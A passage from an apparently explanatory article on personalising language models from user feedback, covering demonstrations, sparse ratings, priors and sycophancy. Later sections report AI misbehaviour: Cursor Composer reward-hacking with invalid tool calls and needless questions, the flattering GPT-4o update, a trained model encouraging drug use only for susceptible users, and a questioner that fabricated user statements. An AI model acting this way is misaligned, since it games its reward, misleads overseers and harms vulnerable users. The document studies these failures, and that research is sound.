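For this developer, training on 46,600 personal examples worked nearly as well as training on 19 times as many from the organisation. Giagnorio and colleagues repeated the comparison between equal amounts of personal and organisational data for 20 developers and found five significant differences, all in favour of the developer's own code. Each personal example is more useful, but most developers have too few, so other people's data helps here for the same reason it helps PReF.

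Many of the largest gains came from repetitive code specific to a project, so the models were learning facts about the project as well as the developer's habits. In one case, the correct completion called a function named readProperty, which the tuned model had learned from the developer's earlier code. If neither of two suggestions contains that name, the model can't learn it from the user's choice between them.

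A code assistant could collect examples for supervised tuning alongside its accept/reject signals. When a developer rejects a suggestion and types something else, the typed code is an example of what the developer wanted. That example is lost if the log records only the rejection.

### Four demonstrations against 500 choices

A demonstration is an example of the output a user wants, which the user writes from scratch or makes by editing a draft. *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* (Shaikh, Lam and colleagues, 2024) introduces DITTO, a method that needs fewer than ten demonstrations. DITTO turns them into comparisons, so the user doesn't have to compare outputs.

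Suppose a user provides four emails. DITTO first tunes the model on them briefly, as in ordinary supervised tuning. The model then writes ten emails for each of the user's four, and DITTO assumes the user would prefer their own email every time. This gives 40 comparisons. DITTO trains the model on them with DPO, has the updated model write new emails, and repeats the process.

Supervised tuning only makes the user's emails more likely, while DITTO also makes the model's usual phrasing less likely. This matters when the user's main complaint is that everything sounds like a chatbot. A small share of DITTO's comparisons rank newer versions of the model above older ones, on the assumption that each round brings the model closer to the user. When Shaikh and colleagues generated all the model's emails at the start, instead of sampling new ones from the current model during training (on-policy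 data), the win rate fell from 70.1 to 57.3 percent.

DITTO's user study had 16 participants, many of them doctoral students used to prompting language models. Each provided four demonstrations, usually by heavily editing GPT-4's drafts, and then judged emails written for two new tasks without knowing which method had produced them.

| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| DITTO | 68.8% |
| Supervised tuning on the same demonstrations | 55.5% |
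| GPT-4 with the demonstrations in the prompt | 51.6% |
| GPT-4 with the participant's own instructions | 46.9% |
| GPT-4 without personalisation | 27.3% |

Each win rate in the DITTO study is an average over comparisons with the other four methods, so DITTO's 68.8 percent isn't comparable to PReF's 67 percent against GPT-4o's default responses. Within the DITTO study, though, supervised tuning of a 7-billion-parameter model on four examples had a higher win rate than GPT-4 following instructions that participants had written and refined themselves.

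Shaikh and colleagues also compared demonstrations with choices by having one of the researchers write four demonstrations and make 500 choices between pairs of the original model's outputs. Training on the 500 choices with DPO gave much worse results than training on the four demonstrations with DITTO. Choices worked better when the pairs came from a model already tuned on the demonstrations, but matching DITTO would still have taken more than 500. At the reading and writing speeds assumed earlier, making 500 choices between 200-word emails would take nearly 14 hours, while writing four such emails would take 40 minutes.

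The information limit doesn't explain this result, since 500 choices can carry up to 500 bits. Shaikh and colleagues attribute it to the original model's outputs all being too far from what the user wanted. If a user who opens emails with a joke has to choose between two stiff, formal ones, the choice contains no information about jokes. A demonstration can show the model something it would hardly ever have produced.

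This comparison involved only one person and tuned the model directly on the choices, which is the least efficient way to use them. Ryan's results suggest that 20 choices can improve results much more when used with a reward model already trained on other preferences. Shaikh and colleagues didn't test such a method, and neither the PReF nor the FSPO experiments included DITTO, so it remains unknown how many choices would match one demonstration in a system that already has a good preference space.

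DITTO also takes more computation. Training on seven demonstrations took about 15 minutes, compared with two for supervised tuning, and each user needs a separate set of additional weights. The tuned models also lost some general abilities and often refused to write programs. Shaikh and colleagues solved this by sending unrelated requests to the original model.

Four emails can teach a model how someone writes emails, but they contain little about how that person likes compound interest explained. Few users could demonstrate a good explanation, because they would have to understand the subject first. They can still tell which of two explanations they understood, and if the model already produces some good explanations, that choice may be enough.

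## What happens when feedback is rare

In most of the experiments described so far, the user answers every question. Users of deployed assistants give feedback far less often. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) counted the ratings in Cider Chat, a chat assistant for programmers with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons on every response. Over nine weeks, 372 users rated about 200 of roughly 36,000 conversation turns, or 0.6 percent. At that rate, an average user would take about three years to give ten ratings.

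A system can lack evidence about a user for three reasons. The user may be new and have no history. They may use the system regularly but rarely give feedback. Or they may have given plenty of feedback when they wanted something different, so that feedback no longer reflects their preferences.

### Who responds

The users who do respond may not be typical. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) analysed conversations that users of Anthropic's assistant Claude had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. About 76 percent of the ratings were positive in October 2024 and 73 percent in November. According to the paper, people who click these buttons are a self-selected group, and the conversations they rate may differ from ordinary ones.

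The share of ratings that are positive can be far from the share of answers a user likes. Suppose a user likes 90 percent of an assistant's answers, but rates only one in 100 of the good ones and one in 20 of the bad ones. Out of 1,000 answers, this user gives nine thumbs-ups and five thumbs-downs. A system that treats these ratings as a random sample will estimate that the user dislikes more than a third of its answers, when the true figure is a tenth.

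Follow-up messages are a more plentiful source of evidence. About two thirds of Cider Chat conversations had at least one, and *Reading Between the Lines* estimates the user's satisfaction from the wording of these messages. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) also studies them and describes them in its subtitle as "noisy as a learning signal". For example, a complaint that the code doesn't run contains no information about the user's taste.

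### How an unusual user comes to look average

When a user has made few choices, the system's estimate of their preferences stays close to its prior. Suppose 95 percent of earlier users liked long answers and 5 percent liked short ones, and people pick the kind they like four times in five. A new user who likes short answers picks one. The system now estimates only a 17 percent probability that this user likes short answers. The probability rises to 46 percent after a second short pick and 77 percent after a third. With a fifty-fifty prior, a single short pick would have raised it to 80 percent.

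Starting with long answers makes sense for the population because it suits 19 in 20 new users. The twentieth has to contradict the system three times before it starts writing short answers, which would take about a year for someone who gives feedback as rarely as the average Cider Chat user. If no earlier user had preferred short answers, a prior copied from the proportions of earlier users with each preference would give that preference a probability of zero, and no number of picks could raise it.

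### Five questions for a new user

A system can also ask new users what they want. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how much five questions help. Its method, CAPE, first learns from other users' complete preference profiles, which record how much each user wants features such as humour, analogies or formal definitions. People who want one feature often want certain others too, and CAPE captures these correlations in a statistical model with about 12,000 parameters.

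For a new user, CAPE picks a feature, asks how much the user wants it on a scale from 1 to 5, and updates its predictions for all the other features. It then chooses the next question by information gain, or asks about the feature whose predicted value is least certain. In one example, CAPE first asks two users about a conversational tone, then asks the one who answers 5 about humour and the one who answers 1 about formal definitions. After five questions, GPT-4.1 writes an answer based on the whole predicted profile, including features CAPE didn't ask about.

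Language models simulated the users, each of whom cared about only two to four features and only answered the questions asked. GPT-4.1 also judged the results. On the scale below, 0 is an answer written without information about the user, and 100 is one written from the user's true profile.

| Method | Medicine | Mathematics | Social reasoning | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average profile, no questions | 73.2 | 74.3 | 82.1 | 72.4 |
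| CAPE, five questions | 77.4 | 80.1 | 87.3 | 78.2 |
| Questioner trained by reinforcement learning | 71.4 | 76.2 | 71.3 | 55.2 |

When feedback is rare, most of the score comes from the prior. Writing for the average profile scored between 72 and 82 without asking anything, and the five questions added four to six points. Choosing the questions adaptively instead of at random reduced the number needed by about one. When Bose and colleagues removed the correlations between features, scores stayed near those of the average profile even with more questions, because most questions were about features the user didn't care about and the answers gave no information about the other features.

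These scores are averages over users, so the average profile can score well even if it fits unusual users poorly. The questions should help those users most, since users close to the average already get suitable answers.

The questioner trained by reinforcement learning, a language model with 8 billion parameters, did worse than the average profile in three of the four subjects. Its only reward came from the final answer, which didn't show which questions had been useful, and in mathematics it settled on the same list of questions for everybody. With more talkative simulated users, it learned to make up earlier statements by the user, and the simulator responded as if they were real.

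CAPE's own weakness is that it needs complete profiles. Simulated users can rate every feature for every task, but few real people would. It also relies on users to say what they want, and the digital artist can only recognise a good image on seeing it.

### CODuel's prior from earlier students

CODuel, the method Puech and colleagues developed for their tutoring benchmark, starts without any profiles and builds its prior from the choices of the students it serves. It describes each student with seven numbers. Six measure how much the student likes each teaching style, and the seventh measures how closely the student's choices follow another model's ratings of which styles suit the question.

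For the first students, CODuel uses no one else's data. It starts with a broad bell curve centred on indifference for each student's preferences, updates the curve after every choice, and shows the two styles with the highest estimated utility.

As sessions finish, CODuel fits a prior to them. This prior is a mixture of bell curves, each describing a recurring kind of student and how much students of that kind vary. The mixture also keeps the original broad curve, for students unlike any before them. After n finished sessions, the broad curve's share of the prior is at least

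$$\frac{20}{20+n}$$

The prior probability of a new kind of student is one half after 20 sessions and one tenth after 180. It keeps falling as sessions accumulate but never reaches zero.

As a new student asks 24 questions, each choice between two answers changes the estimate within every bell curve and also shifts weight towards the curves that predicted the choice best. To select the next pair of styles, CODuel minimises

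$$\text{expected regret now} + \text{questions left} \times \text{expected regret per later question}$$

where regret counts the shortfall of both answers shown. The second term is the lookahead, and it made no significant difference. Neither did the mixture, since a single bell curve did as well as long as its spread came from the data.

CODuel also checks whether sharing data between students helps, using what Puech and colleagues call an evidence gate. Before each choice, one learner predicts it from the shared prior, and another predicts it from this student's choices alone. If the first gave the student's actual choice a probability of 80 percent and the second 60 percent, the shared prior gains ln(0.8/0.6), or about 0.29 points. CODuel adds up the points for each session. Once at least eight students have finished, it uses the shared prior whenever the average gain per student is more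 than half a standard error above zero. With 25 finished students and a standard deviation of 2 points, for example, the standard error is 0.4, so the average gain has to exceed 0.2.

The table shows what percentage of the avoidable regret from random pairs each method removed, for three sets of simulated students. "Shared average" is HierTS, which pulls every new student towards the average of earlier ones.

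| Method | Eight written profiles | Combined traits | Combined traits and quirks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CODuel | 48 | 44 | 46 |
| Each student learned alone | 30 | 27 | 28 |
| Shared average | 23 | 37 | 38 |
| Best fixed weights per student, chosen in hindsight | 85 | 81 | 82 |

Sharing helped later students more, because by then CODuel had more sessions to learn from. Among the first quarter of students to arrive, its avoidable regret was 14 to 16 percent lower than when it learned each student's preferences separately. Among the last quarter, it was 27 to 31 percent lower.

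### When other people's data does harm

On the eight written profiles, the shared average did worse than no sharing. These students varied more than those used in development, so the average described few of them well. The problem was worse when Puech and colleagues had a different language model play the students. The shared average then scored 20 on the written profiles and 29 on the students with quirks, while learning each student alone scored 42 and 40. The shared average still helped on the remaining set, where it scored 44 against 38.

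The evidence gate protects CODuel when users' preferences have nothing in common. Puech and colleagues tested this in a numerical simulation by drawing each user's preferences independently at random. Without the gate, CODuel's avoidable regret was 13 percent higher than when it learned each user alone; with the gate, it was within 1 percent. They also tried to remove the shared patterns from the tutoring data by shuffling the six styles separately for each student. Removing the gate made no measurable difference there, so the evidence that it prevents harm comes only from the numerical simulation.

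The gate tests whether the shared prior helped past students on average, so it can't protect one unusual student in a population where sharing usually works. If sharing helps 19 students in 20, the gate stays open for the twentieth too. That student's only protection is the broad bell curve, whose guaranteed share of the prior has fallen to about 5 percent by the end of a run of 350 students.

The gains on the eight written profiles were very uneven. CODuel scored 61 for a humanities graduate who liked to be asked questions, but only 29 for a student retaking the course. Its average score was higher on every profile than that of CoLSTIM, a rival method that learns each student's preferences separately. The gain ranged from 4 points, for the student retaking the course, to 23 points.

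A prior can also come from the wrong population. Puech and colleagues built a reference method that started with the preferences of the eight student types used in development and could identify which type it was serving. It scored 54 when those types asked about new topics. With new students, its score fell to between 23 and 33, about the same as CODuel, which learned each student's preferences separately. A company that opens its assistant to a new group of users may therefore have to relearn most of its prior.

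### Predicting the missing scores

A regular user who seldom gives feedback still leaves many requests and answers. *COPE* (Cao, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses them by having the model predict the scores the user didn't give. Each user has an embedding of ten learned vectors, which the system places in front of the user's request as if they were extra tokens. When the user does give feedback, they write a comment and give a score.

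To learn from the comment, the system adjusts the embedding's ten vectors to make the model more likely to write that comment about that answer. The model's own weights stay fixed, so whatever the system learns about the user has to go into the embedding.

The score teaches the model to predict this user's scores, which run from 0 to 3. The model writes a guess at the user's comment and then a predicted score $\hat{s}$. If the user's actual score is s, the reward for the prediction is

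$$\mathbf{1}[\hat{s} = s] + \frac{3 - |\hat{s} - s|}{3}$$

An exact prediction earns 2, and a prediction that is off by one earns 0.67.

Finally, COPE trains the model to write better answers for each user. The reward for an answer is the user's score, or the model's prediction of that score if the user didn't give one. Another model checks whether the answer is complete, and incomplete answers get no reward. COPE makes all three updates together after each round of requests.

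The language model Qwen-Flash simulated 256 users. Each made 51 requests during training, on subjects such as travel and shopping, and 17 more in the final test. After each training request, the user gave feedback with a fixed probability. These users also gave the scores below, which are out of 10.

| Method | Feedback on 25% | Feedback on 50% | Feedback on 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 2.36 | 2.36 | 2.36 |
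| Written profile in the prompt | 3.57 | 3.65 | 3.69 |
| Written profile, with training | 4.45 | 4.47 | 4.69 |
| COPE | 4.58 | 4.69 | 4.74 |

Tripling the feedback raised COPE's score by only 0.16. Adding six relevant past interactions to the prompt raised the score by 0.5 to 0.6 at every feedback rate.

COPE and the trained profile method both predict the missing scores, so COPE's small lead shows only that an embedding worked slightly better than a written summary of the user. Cao and colleagues also tested COPE with parts removed, at the 50 percent feedback rate. It reached 3.36 when trained only on the scores users gave, 4.57 with score prediction added, and 4.69 with the comments added as well. But the version that reached 3.36 couldn't train the embedding, so its ten vectors stayed random. The rise to 4.57 therefore combines the benefits of learning about the user and filling in missing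 scores, and the experiment can't separate them.

Even the lowest feedback rate in these tests, 25 percent, is far higher than Cider Chat's. It means a user comments on about 13 of 51 requests, whereas at Cider Chat's rate most users wouldn't rate any of them. Each comment also describes which of the user's wishes the answer met or missed, so it is far more informative than a thumbs-up. The feedback is missing at random, regardless of whether the user liked the answer. If real users mostly respond when they are annoyed, the model will learn to predict scores mainly from bad answers, and it may rate the unscored ones too low.

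### How predicted scores reinforce an early error

A predicted score contains no new information about the user. The model calculates it by applying its current estimate of the user's preferences to another answer, so the score repeats any mistake in that estimate.

Suppose a user gives a long answer the top score because of its worked example, but the model attributes the score to the length. It then predicts high scores for long answers and low scores for short ones. Suppose also that each unrated request multiplies the odds of a long answer by 1.5. From even odds, the model will write a long answer 96 percent of the time after eight unrated requests, although the user has revealed nothing since the first rating. By then the user rarely gets a short answer to rate.

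COPE limits this drift by penalising the model during training for moving too far from its original behaviour, and by using every real score to correct the predictions. How well these corrections work depends on how often real scores arrive. At a feedback rate of 25 percent, one arrives every four requests on average, but at Cider Chat's rate, one would arrive every 180.

The predictions were right often enough to be useful, but many were wrong. Cao and colleagues repeatedly generated two answers to the same request and found 423 pairs in which the simulated user scored one answer higher. The model gave that answer the higher predicted score in 207 pairs, gave the other answer the higher score in 78, and scored the two equally in 138. When the model favoured one answer, it was right 73 percent of the time, but it identified the user's preferred answer in only about half of all 423 pairs.

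Another test shows that COPE can recover from a wrong estimate when feedback is frequent. Partway through training, Cao and colleagues replaced each of 128 users with someone else but kept the previous user's embedding, so the system started with the wrong person's tastes. The personalisation score fell slightly, then recovered and kept rising. When the new users also asked about entirely new subjects, the scores fell further at first but rose again.

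One annotator also compared 204 pairs of answers, one from COPE and one from the trained profile, without knowing which was which. The annotator preferred COPE's answer in 120 pairs and the trained profile's in 36, with 48 ties. Because the annotator was judging which answer suited a simulated user's profile, the result doesn't show whether people would like answers personalised to their own tastes.

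### When old answers no longer hold

A long history can be as unhelpful as none if the user's preferences have changed. In the earlier example, the user picks the preferred length four times in five and the prior is fifty-fifty. After ten short picks in a row, the odds that this user prefers short answers are about a million to one. If the user then starts to prefer long answers, it takes ten long picks to bring the odds back to even.

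A system can adapt faster by giving older answers less weight. Suppose each pick shifts the odds by a factor of four, and every new pick halves the weight of all earlier ones. The odds in favor of one preference then never rise above 16 to one, and a single pick the other way brings them back to about even. A single misclick has the same effect. Discounting also throws away evidence, so it is a poor choice for someone who responds only a few times a year.

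*Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that keep written notes about each user, such as "Avery's favorite beverage is coffee". With the paper's method, PAHF, an agent learns in two ways. If a request is ambiguous and the notes don't settle it, the agent asks a question before acting. If the agent then does the wrong thing, the user corrects it and the agent revises its notes.

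The experiments used a household robot with 40 simulated users and an online shopping assistant with 20. The agents first learned each user's preferences and took a test without any feedback. Then the researchers changed the preferences. A user who had wanted herbal tea when drowsy, for example, now wanted an energy drink. The agents learned again and took a second test. The table shows the percentage of tasks the agents got right.

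| Agent | Household, before | Household, after | Shopping, before | Shopping, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3 | 44.8 | 27.8 | 27.0 |
| Questions only | 54.1 | 35.7 | 34.4 | 56.0 |
| Corrections only | 67.9 | 68.3 | 38.9 | 66.9 |
| Both (PAHF) | 70.5 | 68.8 | 41.3 | 70.3 |

In the household tasks, the agent that could only ask questions did worse after the change than an agent with no memory. Its outdated notes contained an answer to most requests, so it found nothing ambiguous and stopped asking. Corrections avoid this problem because the user gives them whether or not the agent is uncertain.

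In the shopping tasks, by contrast, the agent that only asked questions got twice as many tasks right after the change as the agent without memory. This may be because each product had several features, so the notes more often had gaps that prompted a new question.

Liang and colleagues also prove that when preferences change without warning, an agent that receives no corrections can keep making mistakes on a constant fraction of its tasks. An agent that updates after its first mistake makes at most one mistake per change, at least on requests where its notes appear to settle what the user wants. This limit assumes that the user corrects every mistake, as the simulated users did. If a real user corrects only one mistake in ten, the agent will make ten mistakes on average before it learns of each change.

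A system can also miss a change in a user's preferences because of what it shows them. *PREFER* (Roy, Capponi and Goyal, 2026) describes a system that summarises product reviews by selecting the sentences that best match a user's interests. The user scores each summary, and the system raises or lowers its estimate of their interest in the topics it covered. In one test, a simulated user's interest moved gradually from one topic to another. The system's estimates lagged behind the change, and a version that always selected the best-matching sentences recovered poorly. If every summary is about packaging, for example, the user's scores give the system no evidence of a new interest in fragrance.

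A version that added randomness to the selection recovered better, because it kept including sentences on other topics. But the simulated user scored every summary. For a user who rates one output in 180, nearly all the randomly chosen sentences would make the summaries a little less relevant without giving the system any feedback to learn from.

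## When a user's choices are a poor guide

A system that predicts a user's choices perfectly can still serve the user badly. If a student studying for an exam picks the full worked solution every night, the system will learn that preference within a few choices, and the student may fail.

### Choice, endorsement and benefit

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes several things an AI system could be aligned with. Revealed preferences are what a person's behaviour shows they want. Informed preferences are what they would want if they were rational and knew the facts. Interests are what is good for them, whether or not they want it. For a personal assistant, these are roughly what the user chooses now, would endorse on reflection, and would benefit from.

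Choices are easier to record than a user's considered preferences or what benefits them, but ignorance, addiction or impatience can lead people to choose things that harm them. Reflection corrects some of these errors, but someone has to decide how to correct the recorded choices, and even a fully informed person can want something harmful. Logs don't record benefit directly, though Gabriel argues that most people agree on its core elements, such as health, education and autonomy.

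Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, give the example of a party guest who empties a bowl of potato chips. The guest might want the host to refill the bowl, or to put it out of reach. They turn this into a model of someone scrolling through posts. The person's reflective side still wants to continue after each post with probability q. The impulsive side pulls the person on to the next post with probability p, even if the reflective side has had enough. If a wanted post is worth v and the time spent on any post costs 1, the average value of a visit is

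$$\frac{v-1}{1-q} - \frac{p}{1-p}$$

The first term is the gain from the posts the person wanted, and the second is the time lost on the rest. The table uses v = 2.

| Content | q | p | Posts viewed | Value of the visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| More worthwhile | 0.875 | 0.5 | 9 | 7 |
| More gripping | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| More gripping still | 0.8 | 0.9 | 14 | −4 |

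The second and third rows have the same average visit length, so a platform that measures content by time spent would rate the two changes equally. In the last row, the user's reflective side would foresee a loss and stay away. The platform's figures would rise steadily until the user quit, even if its owners wanted only to please the user.

### The student who prefers answers

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, studied 585 people solving fraction problems, about half of whom could get answers from GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and set three more problems. People who had used the assistant solved 71 percent of these, compared with 77 percent for those who had worked without it.

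Of the people who used the assistant, 61 percent said they used it mainly to get answers. They solved 65 percent of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76 percent. People chose how to use the assistant, so their way of using it may not have caused this difference, although the groups had scored similarly on a pretest.

Dolan (2026) reports a similar result in *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, from a trial with nearly 1,000 high school students in Turkey. Students who practised with an ordinary chatbot scored 48 percent higher on the practice problems than students with only textbooks and notes, but 17 percent lower on the exam that followed, where computers weren't allowed. Most had simply asked the chatbot for the answer. They also thought they had learned as much as the other students, so asking whether the session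 had helped wouldn't have revealed the problem.

Only 3 percent of the 330 students surveyed in *Help Me, But Don't Track Me* (2026) said they wanted a tutor to give them the correct answer directly. The survey and the fractions experiment involved different people, and the paid participants in the experiment had little reason to care about learning fractions. Still, the results suggest that a student can say they prefer hints, choose answers anyway, and do worse on the exam as a result.

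Many evaluations of personal tutors can't detect this harm. The tutoring benchmark described earlier scores a tutor by which answers the student prefers. *Persona Learning from Feedback for Personalized AI Assistants* (2026) has a judge compare two tutors by the student's reactions. Complaints and requests to be taught differently count against the tutor. A tutor that withholds answers from a student who wants them would do badly on both measures, even if the student learned more.

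### The user who prefers flattery

Sycophancy is agreeing with users to please them rather than because they are right. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either took their side or disapproved of what they had done.

People who talked to the flattering version rated themselves about 25 percent more in the right than the others, and were about 10 percent less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its responses higher and were more inclined to use it again. The experiment had no neutral version, so it can't show how much of the difference came from flattery and how much from disapproval.

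A user may not notice when a chatbot flatters them, whereas a student knows when a tutor has given away the answer. Participants often called the flattering chatbot "objective" or "fair", so they might well endorse their choice even after reflecting on it.

People don't always prefer agreement, though. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three large collections of human comparisons. In one, people preferred the more agreeable response 35.5 percent of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9 percent, and the rest were ties. In another, the figures were 15.8 and 14.3 percent. The preference for agreement was often strongest when the user was right.

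Even a small bias can have a large effect after training. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove that training increases sycophancy when agreeing responses are overrepresented among those with high rewards. In the simplest case, all agreeing responses to a false claim have one reward and all corrections have another. If the reward model follows Bradley–Terry and agreement wins a share s of the comparisons, then

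$$\text{new odds of agreeing} = \text{old odds} \times \left(\frac{s}{1-s}\right)^{\beta}$$

where β is how strongly training pursues the reward. Suppose the original model agrees with false claims 20 percent of the time and β is 5. If agreement wins 55 percent of the pooled comparisons, the trained model agrees 41 percent of the time. A personal reward model for a user who picks agreement 70 percent of the time would raise this to 95 percent. For a user who picks it 40 percent of the time, it would lower the rate to 3 percent. Personalisation therefore protects users who dislike flattery and exposes those who like it.

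### Cursor Composer

Composer, Cursor's coding agent, reads files, runs commands and edits code at a developer's request, whereas Cursor Tab only completes what the developer is typing. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (March 2026), Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how Cursor retrains Composer on users' reactions.

Cursor's editor records how users respond to the current version of its model. The company collects billions of tokens from these interactions, converts the responses into rewards, and uses them to adjust all of the model's weights. It then tests the new version to check that nothing has become significantly worse, and releases it. The cycle takes about five hours, so nearly all the feedback is on-policy. Cursor prefers this to training with simulated users because a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it.

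Cursor tested the result by giving different versions of Composer 1.5 to different users. Edits that stayed in the codebase rose by 2.28 percent, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 percent, and response delays fell by 10.3 percent. Without the underlying rates or margins of error, it's hard to judge how large these improvements are.

The model also found ways to score well without doing better work, which is known as reward hacking. Agents act by issuing tool calls, which are structured commands such as a request to open a file. Cursor originally discarded any example that contained an invalid call. Composer learned to issue invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the negative reward that a failed attempt could bring. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

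In the second exploit, Composer asked clarifying questions to avoid making risky edits. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, so it wasn't penalised for code it didn't write. Suppose a good edit earns 1, a bad one loses 1, and a question earns 0. An edit with a 40 percent chance of being good is worth −0.2 on average, so the model scores higher by asking a question, even when the request is clear. Cursor Tab's reward also favours silence over a bad suggestion, but that was intentional, and silence doesn't inconvenience the developer. An unnecessary question wastes the developer's time, which the reward evidently didn't capture well enough. Composer's rate of editing began to fall steeply, and Cursor changed the reward to stabilise it.

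Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a greater risk with real users but also harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, but people trying to get work done will object, so each exploit essentially becomes a bug report. They add that if the reward captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model by definition.

This argument works for exploits that annoy users but not for ones they like. A developer whose agent keeps issuing broken commands will notice, although Cursor says it caught the excessive questions through monitoring rather than complaints. But if Composer praised a developer's flawed design and then built it neatly, the developer might keep the code and not complain, in which case both of Cursor's satisfaction measures would improve. The argument excludes this case by assumption, and even a reward that captured what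 users want could miss what benefits them.

### The GPT-4o update

An update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, was an exploit of the second kind. OpenAI released it to the public on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it on 28 April. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also believes the ratings probably made the sycophancy worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable responses. It didn't measure the effect of the ratings separately, and the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data.

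Before release, the update generally scored well on automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the positive user signals. It later said this was "the wrong call".

Cursor's argument is partly right about this case, since the problem became clear within two days of the full release and user feedback was among the signals OpenAI was watching. But the trial users hadn't exposed the problem, and ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. If an assistant flatters one person in a way that suits only that person, there is no large group of users to notice it.

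### When only a few users are susceptible

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied unreliable user feedback in simulation. They repeatedly trained a small language model with KTO on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, which were played by other language models. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about a harmful temptation, such as drug use. Most users rewarded sound advice, but 2 percent rewarded encouragement to give in.

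The model learned to tell the two groups apart from their background information and encouraged only the susceptible users, even when the background didn't describe them as gullible. Personalising got the most approval, so the model learned to do it with a single set of weights and no personal reward model or preference vector.

Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between this model and the original, but such tests are unlikely to include the cues that trigger the harmful behaviour. The experiment doesn't show how many real people would reward such encouragement, and the researchers note that testing this on real users would raise ethical problems.

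### Whether personalisation increases sycophancy

Giving a model information about a user can make it agree with that user more. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of ordinary chatbot use from 38 college students, then asked five models for advice on personal dilemmas, with and without a memory profile based on each student's conversations. The profile increased agreement by 45 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 percent for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 percent for GPT 4.1 Mini. It made no significant difference for Llama 4 Scout or GPT 5.1.

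Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models with invented users and counted only inappropriate agreement, such as endorsing a false claim. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the question raised the rate of such agreement by an average of 7 percentage points. The rate rose for every model, by 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus at the low end and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini at the high end. A profile of somebody else hardly changed the rate.

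The effects of personalisation also depend on the model's role. Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, found that personalisation generally made nine models more emotionally validating. It also made them more likely to challenge the user's assumptions when they acted as advisers, but more likely to give up their own positions when they acted as social peers.

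Personalisation often increases sycophancy, but the size of the increase varies widely, and some models seem resistant. These studies added descriptions or conversations to the prompt and didn't test preference vectors learned from choices. A vector that represents only length and formality gives the model much less to agree with.

### How the loop narrows and changes preferences

A system learns only about the outputs it shows, and choosing questions efficiently can narrow that range further. For example, once an assistant is confident that a user prefers agreement, it shows two answers that both agree with the user but differ in something else, such as length, so it never checks again whether the user prefers agreement.

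The outputs can also change what the user wants. Liu and colleagues suggest that people who get instant answers come to expect them. In their first experiment, people who had used an assistant and then lost it skipped 20 percent of the final problems, compared with 11 percent for people who never had one. The way the researchers excluded participants may have inflated this gap. In the second experiment, the gap was smaller and not statistically significant.

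Suppose a student picks full solutions 60 percent of the time in September. The tutor starts giving mostly full solutions, the student loses patience with working things out, and by December the student picks them 80 percent of the time. The tutor's predictions have become more accurate and the student likes its answers more. The tutor's record would look much the same in December if the student had always wanted full solutions 80 percent of the time and the tutor had only just learned this. To tell the two cases apart, a developer would have to keep giving some randomly chosen students a mixture of hints and solutions, then compare them with the other students.

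*Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) studies how people and models shift each other's opinions in conversation, and warns that personalised models could create an echo chamber around each user.

Asking users to look back doesn't fully solve this problem. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) measures reflective endorsement by whether a person, judging by their final preferences, would rather things had gone differently, but the student who no longer likes working things out may be content with the tutor that caused the change. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) proposes conditions that depend less on final preferences, including that people have meaningful options, understand the consequences, can refuse or leave, and can still revise their aims.

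### Measuring outcomes later

A tutor's developer could test students without the tutor, as the fractions experiment did, and reward the tutor for the results. Cursor already does a milder version of this by checking whether an edit stays in the codebase as well as whether the developer accepted it.

The drawback is slower and rarer feedback. If a student takes a test after every 24 questions, the tutor gets one score for 24 explanations and can't tell which of them helped. A developer who waits a week for results can't base a five-hour update on them. Jackson and colleagues expect that as coding agents take on longer tasks, feedback will similarly become less frequent but more informative, because users will judge a finished result.

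A later measure can also mislead if it only records whether users are satisfied. The students in Turkey were satisfied with how much they had learned, but they had learned less than they thought. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement after the withdrawal, promised to give more weight to long-term user satisfaction, which could be mistaken in the same way.

Developers may not need delayed outcomes for every kind of content. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using small amounts of additional data to find out which kinds are like chips and which are like salad, so that a platform can keep relying on behaviour for the salad-like content. Another option is to help users reflect before they answer. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) uses a language model to guide them through a conversation about their values. This takes more of the user's time than a click,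 and it can't reveal harm that the user hasn't noticed.

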